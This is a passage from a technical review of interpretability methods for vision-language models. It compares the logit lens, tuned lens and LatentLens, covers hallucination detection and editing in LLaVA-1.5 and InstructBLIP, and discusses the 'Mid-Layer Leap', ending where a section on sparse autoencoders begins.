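In a text-only model, training gives every position a target, the next token. The layers therefore tend to move each vector towards the unembedding row of a likely next token, and the lens can detect this before the final layer. Image positions have almost no targets in LiMBeR or LLaVA-1.5, so training does not reward the model for predicting "horse" at a patch that shows a horse.

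Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, were surprised that the logit lens worked on visual tokens. They connect this to the hypothesis that the layers of text models build a prediction by promoting related words step by step. The same weights run at every position, so they may also promote words at an image position if the visual token is similar enough to the vectors they usually process. This explanation fits frozen models particularly well, since their weights were trained only on text.

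### Object names in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL

Neo and colleagues measured the effect in LLaVA-1.5, which has a fine-tuned language model. They selected 170 COCO images with fairly large objects, decoded the visual tokens of the patches that each object covered, and counted how often the top token was the object's class name. At each image's best layer, this happened for an average of 23.7% of the patches. The best layer was on average layer 25.7 of 33, counting the input as a layer. In Qwen2-VL-2B, also fine-tuned, the average was 6.5% on 253 images, and the best layer was on average layer 25.1 of 29.

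Choosing the best layer for each image raises the score. Suppose layer 24 gives the right name for 30% of the patches in one image and 10% in another, and layer 27 does the reverse. The best-layer average is 30%, although each layer averages 20%. Neighbouring layers probably agree more than in this example, so the real inflation may be small. Still, the average at any fixed layer of LLaVA-1.5 can't be above 23.7% and is probably lower.

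Requiring the exact class name has the opposite effect, because it excludes other words that fit the image. On a patterned sweater, Neo and colleagues found "swe" but also "diam", apparently the start of "diamond", and "cross". On a child's face, they found "look" and "gaz" instead of "face". None of these is a COCO class. In *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024) had a similar problem when they used the lens to classify patches. They suspect that "person" scores poorly because the model tends to produce more specific words such as "doctor", "skier" and "girl", whereas a banana or a toothbrush is usually called by its class name.

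A random token would almost never be the right name, so even 6.5% is far above chance. The low figure for Qwen2-VL may partly come from its vocabulary, which is several times larger than LLaVA's and includes many Chinese words, so more tokens compete with the English class name. Qwen2-VL also produces some correct names in early layers, where LLaVA produces none. Its long joint training on images and text seems a likelier reason than the cross-attention connector Neo and colleagues cite, since Qwen2-VL instead uses an MLP that merges neighbouring patches.

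### The same rise in a frozen model

Wei applied the logit lens to the 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which keeps its language model, Vicuna, frozen. InstructBLIP's connector is a small transformer that condenses the image into 32 visual tokens, so its tokens don't correspond to patches. Wei decoded every visual token at every layer for 400 images from COCO and Winoground, a set of deliberately confusable image pairs, and checked whether the decoded word appeared in a human caption. Almost none did in the early layers. The share that did began to rise around layer 10 of 40 and fell slightly after layer 30. Since InstructBLIP's language model is frozen, the late rise doesn't require fine-tuning the language model.

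Wei also varied the text prompt, using ordinary instructions, random tokens, or an empty prompt. In LLaVA-1.5 the curves nearly overlapped. In InstructBLIP the empty prompt gave the most correct words between layers 13 and 30, then fell well below the ordinary instructions. In LLaVA-1.5, as in LiMBeR, the visual tokens come before the prompt and can't depend on it. InstructBLIP's connector reads the instruction before it produces the visual tokens, so changing the prompt changes the tokens. This difference in design is a simpler explanation than Wei's suggestion that the model may associate more freely from the image without an instruction.

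### Nine frozen models

Krojer and colleagues applied the logit lens to nine frozen models, though all of them use MLP connectors rather than linear projections. GPT-5 judged the top five tokens from the logit lens by the same standard as for the embedding lens. In the early layers of every model, it found a fitting word for fewer than 25% of visual tokens. At layers 24 and 30, the share reached 60–80% in the OLMo models.

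These percentages can't be compared directly with the 23.7% for LLaVA-1.5, because the GPT-5 evaluation required only one of five words to fit, whereas Neo and colleagues considered only the top token and accepted only one name.

The low early figures are partly due to a limitation of the logit lens. For the same OLMo models, the embedding lens finds fitting words for at least 34% of visual tokens from the input onwards. Some early visual tokens must therefore contain word-related information that the unembedding matrix doesn't pick up. A steep rise in the logit lens figures could mean either that the model is adding new content or that it is moving existing content into the directions used for output.

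Three of the nine pairs show little rise: Llama 3 with SigLIP, Llama 3 with DINOv2, and Qwen2 with SigLIP. Averaged over the tested layers, the logit lens yields fitting words for only 7–11% of their visual tokens. Yet models with SigLIP generally write good captions, so a language model can apparently use visual tokens without ever making them decodable by the logit lens.

Neither the encoder nor the language model alone explains the three exceptions, because every encoder and language model involved also appears in a pair that does show a late rise. The length of the visual tokens might contribute, since the very long ones in Llama 3 and Qwen2 are hard to turn towards an unembedding row. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2 still shows the rise with DINOv2, whose visual tokens are longer than SigLIP's.

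### Does a trained lens work better?

The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes how this assumption can fail even on text, because a model may represent the same feature differently at different depths. The lens gave implausible predictions for BLOOM and for GPT-Neo, an earlier model from the group that made GPT-J. A poor result on LiMBeR's visual tokens would therefore be risky to interpret without first checking that the lens works for GPT-J on text.

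The tuned lens tries to correct for these differences by training a small translator for each layer:

`ĥ = h + W h + b`

The matrix W starts at zero, so before training the tuned lens is identical to the logit lens. Training adjusts W and the offset b until decoding ĥ gives nearly the same word probabilities as the model's final output at that position. Krojer and colleagues trained these translators on about 1.15 million visual tokens from 2,000 images, for the three pairs with the worst logit-lens results and the pair with the best.

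| Frozen model | Interpretable with logit lens | Interpretable with tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3 8B and DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2-7B and SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% |
| OLMo-7B and CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% |

The percentages are averages over layers. For OLMo with CLIP, the tuned lens did better in early layers, as intended, but its results fell by 31 to 44 percentage points between layers 24 and 31.

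The translators are trained to imitate the model's final output, which is probably part of the problem. That target makes sense for text, where the final output is a trained prediction. But caption training never required the output at an image position to describe anything, so a translator that imitates it more closely may describe the patch less well. However, a translator near the end of the model should have little left to correct, so such a large drop there could also mean that the translator was poorly trained.

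### How the readings go wrong

The logit lens can only return one vocabulary item at a time, and the vocabulary consists largely of pieces of words, so someone has to decide, for example, that "diam" on a sweater means "diamond" and not "diameter". Neo and colleagues made educated guesses like this when they labelled their example images, so the labels look somewhat clearer than the model's output. Krojer and colleagues report that the lens also returns punctuation, characters that don't display properly, and Chinese words unrelated to the image.

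Visual tokens that decode to words in other languages can still be correct. In one image, LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens decoded to the Chinese and Korean words for "year" and "month". An automatic check for English names would count these as failures even where the meaning was right. Neo and colleagues found this odd because earlier work had found the opposite pattern in Llama, from which LLaVA's language model derives. Llama's middle layers decoded to English words while the model was processing other languages.

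In a photograph of apples, the logit lens decoded some background patches to numbers that may have been the count of the apples. Neo and colleagues replaced the visual tokens at those positions with an average vector, and LLaVA-1.5's description stayed the same. They suggest that the numbers may be artefacts of the language model's processing. But the numbers still appeared in the lens after the replacement, so the language model must have produced them from something else, perhaps from earlier patches through attention. Since the replacement didn't remove the numbers, the experiment doesn't show whether LLaVA-1.5 uses them. It does show that a word decoded at a patch may not describe that patch, or even depend on what the connector put there.

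The logit lens can also return a word that would come next instead of one that describes the patch. When Krojer and colleagues gave OLMo with CLIP an image containing written words, the lens returned "potato" at a patch showing the word "couch", presumably from the phrase "couch potato". In other cases it returned the word that actually came next in the written text. A judge would probably reject "potato" as a description of the patch, but the error is informative because OLMo is frozen. The model continued from a picture of the word "couch" much as it would from the word itself, which suggests that the visual token was already working like the word.

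The same effect makes the lens's output for ordinary objects harder to interpret. At the word "cat" in text, the logit lens tends to give the words likely to come next. If a patch of fur decodes to "cat", the language model may be processing the visual token less like the word "cat" and more like a context in which "cat" is a likely next word. The logit lens can't show whether "cat" is a description of the patch or a prediction of the next word.

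### Real and hallucinated objects

Vision-language models sometimes hallucinate, which here means that they mention objects that aren't in the image. Jiang and colleagues used the logit lens to detect this in InstructBLIP, with its frozen language model, and in the fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, both in versions with 7 billion weights. For an object o, they calculated the probability of its name at every visual token and every layer and kept the highest value:

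`c_o = max over layers l and positions i of p(o | h_l at i)`

Jiang and colleagues call c_o the internal confidence. LLaVA-1.5's caption for a photograph of a brick church mentioned a clock, a car and two people. The internal confidence was 98% for "clock", 7% for "car" and 2% for "person". Jiang and colleagues later treated any object with a confidence under 10% in LLaVA-1.5 as a likely hallucination, so they would have kept only the clock.

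They tested how well internal confidence separates real from hallucinated objects in the captions of 5,000 COCO images. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen real object scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one. The baseline, the probability the model gave to the object's name while writing the caption, scored 0.55 for InstructBLIP and 0.47 for LLaVA-1.5, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Internal confidence scored 0.83 and 0.68. The visual tokens therefore contain information about which objects are present that the probability of the written word doesn't reflect.

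The information is also concentrated in the patches that show the object. For LLaVA-1.5, Jiang and colleagues mapped the logit-lens probability of the object's name at each patch and used the map to separate the object from its background. This classified 76.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 67.3% for a map of the attention from the generated words to each patch. They didn't try it on InstructBLIP, whose visual tokens don't correspond to fixed places in the image.

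### What happens when the words are removed?

A correlation between decoded words and image content doesn't show that the language model uses the words. Jiang and colleagues therefore edited the visual tokens. They passed an object's name through the language model as text and took the vector t at its last token from an intermediate layer. At one chosen layer, they then changed every visual token k that pointed at least partly in the direction of t:

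`k' = k − α · (k · t / |t|²) · t`

If k = (4, 3) and t = (2, 0), then α = 1 gives k' = (0, 3), which has no component along t. The edits used α = 1.5 for InstructBLIP and α = 3.5 for LLaVA-1.5, and the latter would turn k into (−10, 3). Because both values are above 1, the edits push the visual tokens past zero along the word's direction, to the opposite side.

They applied the edit to 5,000 images, removing either hallucinated or real objects that the model had mentioned.

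| | InstructBLIP, frozen language model | LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated objects that disappeared when edited singly | 83.3% | 86.0% |
| Real objects that disappeared when edited singly | 16.2% | 6.9% |
| Hallucinated objects in the original captions | 4,545 | 4,372 |
| Hallucinated objects after editing out all hallucinations | 2,672 | 3,348 |
| Hallucinated objects after editing out all real objects | 5,078 | 4,583 |

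Removing hallucinated objects reduced their number by 41% in InstructBLIP and 23% in LLaVA-1.5, while the number of correctly mentioned objects hardly changed. In the control in the last row, edits along the directions of real objects slightly increased hallucination, so disturbing the visual tokens in just any direction doesn't produce the benefit.

The reductions are much smaller than the removal rates because the new captions contain new hallucinations. Removing some unsupported objects seems to lead the models to mention others. When Jiang and colleagues tried to remove all of an image's hallucinations at once, about 74% disappeared in InstructBLIP and 73% in LLaVA-1.5. These rates imply that roughly 1,500 of the 2,672 hallucinated objects in InstructBLIP's new captions were new, as were about 2,200 of the 3,348 in LLaVA-1.5's.

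A more practical test on 500 other images used internal confidence, not the correct answers, to choose which objects to remove. The edits reduced hallucinated objects from 564 to 419 in InstructBLIP and from 583 to 444 in LLaVA-1.5, compared with the same decoding method without edits.

The edits are good evidence that directions related to words can affect the caption. They are weaker evidence about the logit lens itself, because t is a vector from text processing, not a row of the unembedding matrix. The practical test used the lens to choose which objects to remove, but used a different set of directions to remove them.

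Real objects mostly stayed in the captions after the edit, which limits how much the edited direction can explain. If a horse reached the caption only through the "horse" direction, removing that direction should have removed the horse. Jiang and colleagues think hallucinated objects are easier to erase because the visual tokens represent them more weakly. Related directions, such as those for a saddle or a mane, may also support real objects. In LLaVA-1.5, the edit came only at layer 19, so the text positions may already have taken in information about the object.

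The best layer for the edit also differed between the models. In InstructBLIP it was layer 1, with t taken from layer 2. Wei found almost no correct words with the logit lens in the early layers of the larger InstructBLIP. If the smaller version behaves similarly, text-derived directions already affect captions at a depth where the logit lens yields very few correct words. In LLaVA-1.5, the middle layers worked best and many combinations of layers were usable, whereas most combinations in InstructBLIP reduced the number of correctly mentioned objects. Jiang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have aligned LLaVA's visual tokens more closely with text, so this kind of edit may generally be less precise in frozen models.

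### Training visual tokens to name their patches

The lens doesn't produce clear maps in every recent model. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, often found scattered or confusing ones in Qwen2.5-VL. Their remedy is to train for readability. While fine-tuning on images with a box drawn around a named object, they add a second loss at the visual tokens of the last layer. For a cat, it is

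`lens loss = − mean inside the box of log p(cat) − mean outside the box of log(1 − p(cat))`

The first term rewards patches in the box for decoding to "cat", and the second penalises patches elsewhere for doing so. The training objective adds half of this loss to the usual text loss. The added loss gives the image positions targets, which the text loss does not, and its gradient pulls the final vector of a patch in the box directly towards the unembedding row for "cat".

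| Test | Model | Original | Fine-tuned with text loss | Fine-tuned with both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of lens map and object (RefCOCO) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.4 | 61.2 | 67.8 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.2 | 65.1 | 71.2 |
| Yes-or-no questions about objects (POPE) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.2 | 90.0 | 92.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.8 | 90.5 | 93.9 |
| General questions (VQAv2) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.8 | 78.9 | 79.0 |
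| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.5 | 80.6 | 80.9 |

The better maps are expected, since the loss trains for them directly. The improvement on POPE is more interesting because the models answer those questions in text. Some of that improvement also appeared with different training data. When Esmaeilkhani and Latecki trained Qwen2.5-VL only on images with descriptions of particular objects, its POPE accuracy was 87.9% with both losses and 86.3% with the text loss alone. The models also became better at pointing to objects from categories they hadn't trained on. LLaVA-1.5's median error was 9.2 pixels with both losses and 13.0 with the text loss alone. But only the lens loss uses the boxes, so the extra information about where objects are could account for part of these gains.

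Esmaeilkhani and Latecki think the original maps are poor because attention mixes visual tokens with text, causing them to lose their local content. But in the layout they describe, the text comes after the image, so it can't change the visual tokens, although earlier patches can. The lack of any training target at image positions is probably more important, especially in the last layer, where nothing keeps the outputs at those positions readable.

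This training updated both language models, so the results don't show how a frozen model would process more readable visual tokens. Even in these models, scores on general questions were only 0.1 to 0.3 points higher than with the text loss alone.

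## Do visual tokens match words in context better than isolated words?

The embedding lens and the logit lens each compare a visual token with a fixed list of vectors, one per vocabulary token. A language model uses these vectors only at its input and output. The layers in between add information from the preceding text, so "stories" has one vector in "a book of short stories" and a different one in "building with many stories", where it means floors. A visual token might resemble one of these context-dependent vectors and still be far from every vector on either list. Krojer and colleagues built LatentLens to look for such matches.

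### How LatentLens works

The method needs a large store of vectors for words in context. Krojer and colleagues took 2.99 million phrases from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with human-written descriptions of individual regions, such as "multiple cows standing in a field". They ran every phrase through the language model as ordinary text and saved vectors from the residual stream at eight layers: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and two near the end (30 and 31 in OLMo).

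The store keeps at most 20 randomly chosen vectors per token at each layer, so a common word like "white" is represented in only 20 of its many contexts. The phrases contain 26,862 different tokens, so each layer has at most about 537,000 vectors. Building the store takes about 13 hours for each language model, but searching it takes 29 milliseconds per image.

LatentLens labels a visual token from any layer by computing its cosine similarity with every stored vector, across all eight layers, and returning the five closest.

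In one LatentLens example, the patch shows part of a tower, and a close match is the vector for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". Attention can mix the preceding words into that vector. The match is therefore with clocks on a tower, whereas the word embedding of "clocks" is the same in any phrase. For a patch of a church tower, LatentLens returned accurate matches of this kind at every layer, while the logit lens gave a few fitting words only at a late layer.

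Words that come after the matched word can't affect its vector. For example, another patch matched "stars" in "five stars on the side of the bus". The language model had processed only "five" before "stars", so the mention of a bus gives no information about the patch, although a reader who sees the whole phrase may think it does. Krojer and colleagues checked 50 matches that already seemed to fit and found that the preceding words improved the description in 64% of cases, made no difference in 28% and were misleading in 8%.

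A stored vector often belongs to a piece of a word, but LatentLens shows the whole word. For instance, "belfry" is split into "b", "elf" and "ry". If the match is with "b", the language model produced that vector before processing the rest of the word, so the whole word contains information that the vector didn't. The other two lenses show only the piece, which gives LatentLens a slight advantage in any comparison.

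### The main result

GPT-5 judged the five words from each lens by the same standard as before. It received only the matched words, because whole phrases led it to find connections that weren't there. As a result, it may have rejected some good matches from LatentLens. For example, "stories" is a poor label for a building without the words "building with many" before it.

Across 15 models and all the layers tested, GPT-5 found a fitting word for an average of 68% of visual tokens with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens. Nine of the models have a frozen language model and an MLP connector. The other six are off-the-shelf models whose developers also trained the language model on images.

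| Models | Language model | Interpretable with LatentLens |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models trained by Krojer and colleagues | frozen | mostly 60–85% at each layer |
| Molmo-7B-D | fine-tuned | 86% |
| Molmo-72B | fine-tuned | 78% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B | fine-tuned | 55–62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B | fine-tuned | 33–35% |

These figures imply an average of roughly 75% for the frozen models and 58% for the others, so the result is stronger where the language model was never trained on images. The lowest values in the frozen group, around 53%, come from the final layer of some OLMo models. LatentLens also works on the pairs where the logit lens did poorly. The share rises from 7.2% with the logit lens to 77.4% with LatentLens for Llama 3 with DINOv2, and from 10.8% to 74.3% for Qwen2 with SigLIP.

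Krojer and colleagues have no explanation for the low scores of the two large models. They attribute Molmo's high scores to an OLMo language model, but both of these Molmo versions use Qwen2. The embedding lens finds fitting words for 70% of the visual tokens in Molmo-72B, compared with under 20% in the frozen Qwen2-7B models. Training the language model on images may have brought its visual tokens closer to isolated words, although the models also differ in size and training data.

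*Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) repeats the LatentLens test on four models, including two versions of Qwen3-VL, with the same kind of judge. Some of the nearest neighbours were meaningless blank tokens with high cosine similarity, mainly in the middle layers of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. To exclude them, 32 neighbours were searched and the top five that weren't blank were kept. A competing method, the verbalization lens, scored at least as well as LatentLens on all four models. Words in context may therefore not be the best available comparison, even if they are much better than isolated words.

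The randomly drawn examples are less consistent than the averages. For one patch in OLMo with SigLIP, the embedding lens gave "hairy", "Skinny" and "flashy", and the matching phrases are about swirling grass, white swirls and a cat's frizzy tail. These phrases all seem to describe a texture. Another patch in the same model matches phrases about the sun gleaming on water, a disassembled bicycle and a bathing suit, which have little in common.

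### The Mid-Layer Leap

LatentLens also reports which layer each match came from. In OLMo with SigLIP, most matches for visual tokens at the input come from layer 8 rather than from the earliest stored layers, where the language model normally receives plain words. From layer 8 onwards, visual tokens match text from their own layer. In Qwen2 with SigLIP, the closest text comes from layer 16 whichever layer the visual token is in, and matches in the Llama 3 models also tend to come from a single layer.

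Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. Their explanation is that the image encoder and connector have already done the kind of processing that the early layers do for text, such as combining a word with its surroundings. Visual tokens also change little as they pass through a frozen model, which would explain why some pairs stay with one layer. The six off-the-shelf models also show a leap, though in Qwen2-VL it goes only to layer 4.

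There is another possible explanation for which layer wins. The vectors that a model holds for different words at one layer usually have a large component in common. If visual tokens happen to share that component, they will be closer to every word at that layer, whether or not the word fits. Take a visual token v = (3, 1, 0), where the first number is the common component, the second stands for "cat" and the third for "dog":

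| Stored vector | Values | Cosine similarity with v |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" at layer 1 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.32 |
| "dog" at layer 16 | (3, 0, 1) | 0.90 |
| "cat" at layer 16 | (3, 1, 0) | 1.00 |

A visual token has a higher cosine similarity to the wrong word at layer 16 than to the right word at layer 1. Within layer 16, the right word is still the closer match, so a component shared by all of a layer's text vectors could determine which layer the matches come from without making the matched words meaningless. Krojer and colleagues looked for a few unusually large dimensions that might dominate cosine similarity and found no systematic sign of them. But a shared component can be spread over all dimensions, and LatentLens doesn't subtract it. Repeating the search after subtracting each layer's average text vector would show how much of the leap to later layers remains.

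The same distinction may explain a result that seems to conflict with LatentLens. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) reports that, in models that place visual tokens in the input sequence, these tokens move gradually towards text over the layers. Part of the evidence is a plot of image and text vectors along the three directions in which they vary most, where the two groups start apart and later merge. The groups can be far apart because all the vectors in each group share some component, even if the differences between patches that remain without it still correspond to differences between words.

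In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that doesn't depend on cosine similarity. They retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B so that its visual tokens skip the early layers and enter at a later one. The original model averaged 52.7 over four groups of tests, compared with 53.3 when the tokens entered at layer 5, 52.9 at layer 6, 51.9 at layer 8 and 51.3 at layer 10. The model evidently needs very little of what the first few layers do to visual tokens, as the leap would suggest. But retraining lets the tokens adapt to whichever layer they enter, and the best entry point is earlier than layers 8 to 16. The model also wasn't frozen, so a more direct test would be to keep OLMo's weights fixed and train a connector to feed it at layer 8.

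### Which kinds of training produce readable tokens?

Krojer and colleagues retrained the OLMo and CLIP pair under several conditions. In the original run, 72.3% of visual tokens had fitting words, averaged over layers.

| Change to the original run | Change in interpretable tokens (percentage points) | Matches shared with the original run, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Different random seed | +0.4 | 2.5 |
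| Linear connector | −0.2 | 2.1 |
| One-sentence captions | −2.5 | 1.8 |
| Unfrozen language model | +5.5 | 1.9 |
| Location task, frozen language model | −34.2 | 0.0 |
| Location task, unfrozen language model | −30.2 | 0.0 |

The small effects of a linear connector and short captions suggest that the result may also hold for LiMBeR, which uses both. The 5.5-point rise with an unfrozen language model is harder to interpret. In a separate run of the original set-up, the share was 75.1% halfway through training and 71.3% at the end, so a difference of about four points may not be meaningful, and 5.5 points is only slightly larger.

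For the location task, the model learned to answer "Where is [object]?" with "top" or "bottom" instead of writing captions. None of the matches from the original run remained, and GPT-5 accepted only a few generic words, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". The resemblance between visual tokens and fitting words therefore depends on something about the captioning task, not just on connecting an image encoder to a language model.

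The location task also shows a limit of LatentLens. To locate a dog, a model has to distinguish patches that show a dog from patches that don't. If the model learned the task, its visual tokens contained information about objects in a form that LatentLens didn't detect. In that case, a low score is weak evidence that a visual token contains no information about the image, and a language model may be able to use an image without word-like tokens.

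Krojer and colleagues also followed the original set-up during training, with both OLMo and CLIP frozen:

| Training steps | Examples seen | Layers 0–1 | Layers 2–31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | 13.3% | 11.3% |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 67.0% | 17.0% |
| 6,000 | 48,000 | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| 12,000 | 96,000 | 71.0% | 71.4% |

After 1,000 training steps, most visual tokens match fitting words at the input but no longer do so a few layers later. Krojer and colleagues say the alignment forms at the input and then spreads to deeper layers as training continues. Since OLMo's weights never change, the spread must come entirely from the connector, which learns to produce tokens that still match fitting words after passing through OLMo's layers.

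The connector could achieve this by giving the visual tokens larger norms, which would make it harder for the layers to change their direction. Fan and colleagues tested the effect of norm in LLaVA-1.5 by multiplying the projected visual tokens by 0.01. The layers then changed the tokens much more, as they do with text, and the model understood images less well. It would be easy to measure from saved connectors whether the norms of OLMo's visual tokens grow between steps 1,000 and 6,000.

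### How much does the scoring inflate the result?

GPT-5's instructions allowed abstract and global matches as well as concrete ones, and an abstract word needed only some semantic relation to the region or even to the whole image. Between 65% and 75% of the accepted matches were concrete. If each visual token had only one accepted match, counting only concrete matches would lower the 68% to between 44% and 51%. The actual figure is probably higher, because a token with an abstract match may also have a concrete one.

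The most frequent abstract matches were "foreground", "background" and "backdrop", which fit some part of almost any photograph. The most frequent concrete matches were "black", "white" and "gray". These colour words can be correct without showing that a visual token identifies an object, though about half of all matches are nouns.

The choice of captions also favours LatentLens. Every phrase in its store describes part of a photograph, so even a badly chosen word has some chance of fitting. The embedding lens searches the full vocabulary, so it can match Qwen2's visual tokens to fragments of computer code such as ".urlencoded". Some of the difference between 68% and 32% may therefore come from the candidate words rather than the use of context. Restricting the embedding lens to the 26,862 tokens found in the captions would separate the two effects.

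LatentLens might score about 12% even if its matches had nothing to do with the patch, judging by the connector after 100 training steps. But the model trained on the location task still scored about 38%, mostly from generic words that would suit many images. The right baseline depends on whether one wants to exclude only accidental matches or uninformative ones too. Most of the frozen models score far above both figures, but Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B score 33–35%, below the higher one. A cleaner baseline would come from having GPT-5 judge each patch against the five words retrieved for a patch in a different image.

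Results with smaller stores support the same conclusion. Across three of the frozen pairs and four layers, LatentLens averaged 71.6% with the full store, 67.3% with a random 1% of the vectors, and 58.4% with 0.1%. The full store has about 2.5 million vectors across its eight layers, so about 2,500 were enough for most visual tokens to have an acceptable word among their five matches. Krojer and colleagues conclude that a smaller store makes the descriptions less precise but doesn't make the tokens uninterpretable. This also means the score barely reflects the loss of precision.

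Even the full store limits how precise a match can be. For 20 visual tokens, Krojer and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the words before the match and kept the versions with the highest cosine similarity. Changing "A white and black peaked building" to "grand arched beige building" raised the similarity from 0.415 to 0.463. In seven of the 20 cases, a different word overtook the original best match, so the ranking partly depends on which 20 contexts were in the store.

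Fan and colleagues used a much stricter standard. They took the visual tokens inside the outlines of labelled COCO objects in LLaVA-1.5 and checked whether the object's name was among the five nearest word embeddings. This was true of about 2% of these tokens at the input and about 10% after layer 7. Under GPT-5's standard, the embedding lens typically scored 11–35% on the off-the-shelf models. Requiring the exact name is too strict, as it was with the logit lens, but the gap shows how much the percentage of interpretable tokens depends on the definition.

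### Are readable tokens more useful to the model?

As with the embedding lens, models with more interpretable tokens don't write better captions. These are the four frozen pairs with published averages for LatentLens:

| Frozen model | Interpretable with LatentLens | Caption score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and DINOv2 | 77.4% | 4.46 |
| Qwen2-7B and SigLIP | 74.3% | 6.77 |
| OLMo-7B and CLIP | 72.3% | 6.60 |
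| Llama 3 8B and SigLIP | 62.3% | 6.95 |

The pair with the most interpretable tokens produces by far the worst captions. The words that match DINOv2's visual tokens may be too general to support a good caption. In an example from Krojer and colleagues involving written text, CLIP's visual tokens matched the words shown in the image, whereas DINOv2's matched words such as "screenshot". "Screenshot" can be correct, and a judge might well accept it, but a model can't recover the text from it.

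Krojer and colleagues haven't shown that the matched words affect what the model writes. They tried setting about 30% of the visual tokens to zero, choosing either interpretable or uninterpretable ones, to see which mattered more for captions. But some of the language models behaved so strangely that Krojer and colleagues left the results out of the paper. When a reviewer asked whether the matches influence the model's behaviour, they replied that they don't know. In their plain-language summary for the ICML conference, however, they write that they expected a language model to make sense of images only by translating them into meaningful words, and that this proved correct. Their evidence supports a resemblance between visual tokens and words, but not the claim that the model can make sense of images only through such a translation.

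Fan and colleagues came closest to a causal test by removing visual tokens from LLaVA-1.5. They found that about 40% of the visual tokens are nearly the same for every image. Most of these, about 30% of all visual tokens, also receive little attention and have no meaningful word among their nearest embeddings. Removing that 30% raised the average test score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other visual tokens lowered it to 50.1. Tokens closer to text therefore matter more in this fine-tuned model. The nearby words may not be the reason, though, because the 30% also carry little or no information about the image.

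Some of the frozen models may contain a similar division. In Llama 3 with CLIP and Qwen2 with CLIP, the similarity between a visual token and its best match at layer 16 tends to be either 0.15–0.2 or 0.35–0.4. Krojer and colleagues suggest that the lower group may be background patches. A natural next experiment would be to remove each group separately, which wouldn't require a judge.

### Going from words to images

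In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) tested the match in the opposite direction. They took the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at some layer and constructed an image whose visual tokens resemble that vector at the same layer. If a different model identifies the image as Jupiter, the word's vector must correspond to something visual.

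They average the vectors at the word's own positions and subtract the average for 100 unrelated words. This removes the common component, which they say would otherwise dominate cosine similarity. For the image, they subtract the average visual token of a plain grey picture and then take a weighted average over patches:

`image vector = Σ_i a_i · (p_i − grey average)`

Here p_i is the visual token at patch i, and the weight a_i is larger for patches near the centre and for those already similar to the word. The image starts out grey, and 600 optimisation steps then raise the cosine similarity between the image vector and the word vector.

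Optimisation of this kind easily produces meaningless patterns that happen to suit one model. To discourage this, Wybitul and colleagues build the picture from layers ranging in resolution from 8 × 8 to 448 × 448 pixels, and add random shifts and noise at every step. GPT-5, which plays no part in the optimisation, then names what the picture shows in one word.

The experiment covered over 100 concepts at seven layers of Gemma 3 4B. With a hint about the category, GPT-5 recognised more than 50% of animals, 70% of seasons, 50% of activities and 30% of celebrations at layer 1. However, there are only four seasons, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. Without hints, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals, at around 45% in layers 1 and 5, and the test included only ten of them. Even with hints, it recognised almost no famous people or nationalities. Some of the images contained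 the written word instead of a picture, so part of the success comes from a match between text and images of text.

The optimisation may miss a suitable image, so a failure is hard to interpret. A success shows only that some image matches the word, not that ordinary photographs do. Wybitul and colleagues also compared the vectors for "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit. In early and late layers, each word was more similar to its own fruit. In Gemma's middle layers, both words were more similar to white noise than to either set of photographs, and the constructed images failed there too. InternVL 3 8B, another vision-language model, had no such problem in its middle layers.

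The result at layer 1 is compatible with the Mid-Layer Leap because Wybitul and colleagues compare images only with text from the same layer. A word can match its image there even if text from a later layer would be closer. Their method also avoids two weaknesses of LatentLens, since it needs no collection of captions and GPT-5 must produce the word instead of approving one of five.

But Gemma 3's language model learned from both images and text during its main training, and only the image encoder stayed frozen, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The language model's first layer could have learned to treat pictures and words alike, which GPT-J's first layer could not have. Wybitul and colleagues' method needs only gradients through the model, so it would also run on LiMBeR, where any match at layer 1 would have to come from the projection and from weights that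 GPT-J learned from text.

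## At which layers do visual tokens begin to use the model's language features?

LatentLens compares a visual token with whole vectors, each belonging to one word in one caption. A language model's vector for a word usually combines several pieces of information, such as the word's meaning, its grammatical role and the topic of the text. Interpretability researchers call these pieces features, and many think a model represents each one as a direction in the residual stream and adds the directions together. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to split such a sum into its features. For some language models, researchers have published an SAE for every layer, trained only on text. Applying these SAEs to visual tokens can show at which layer the tokens start to resemble combinations of text features.

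### How an autoencoder trained on text can test images

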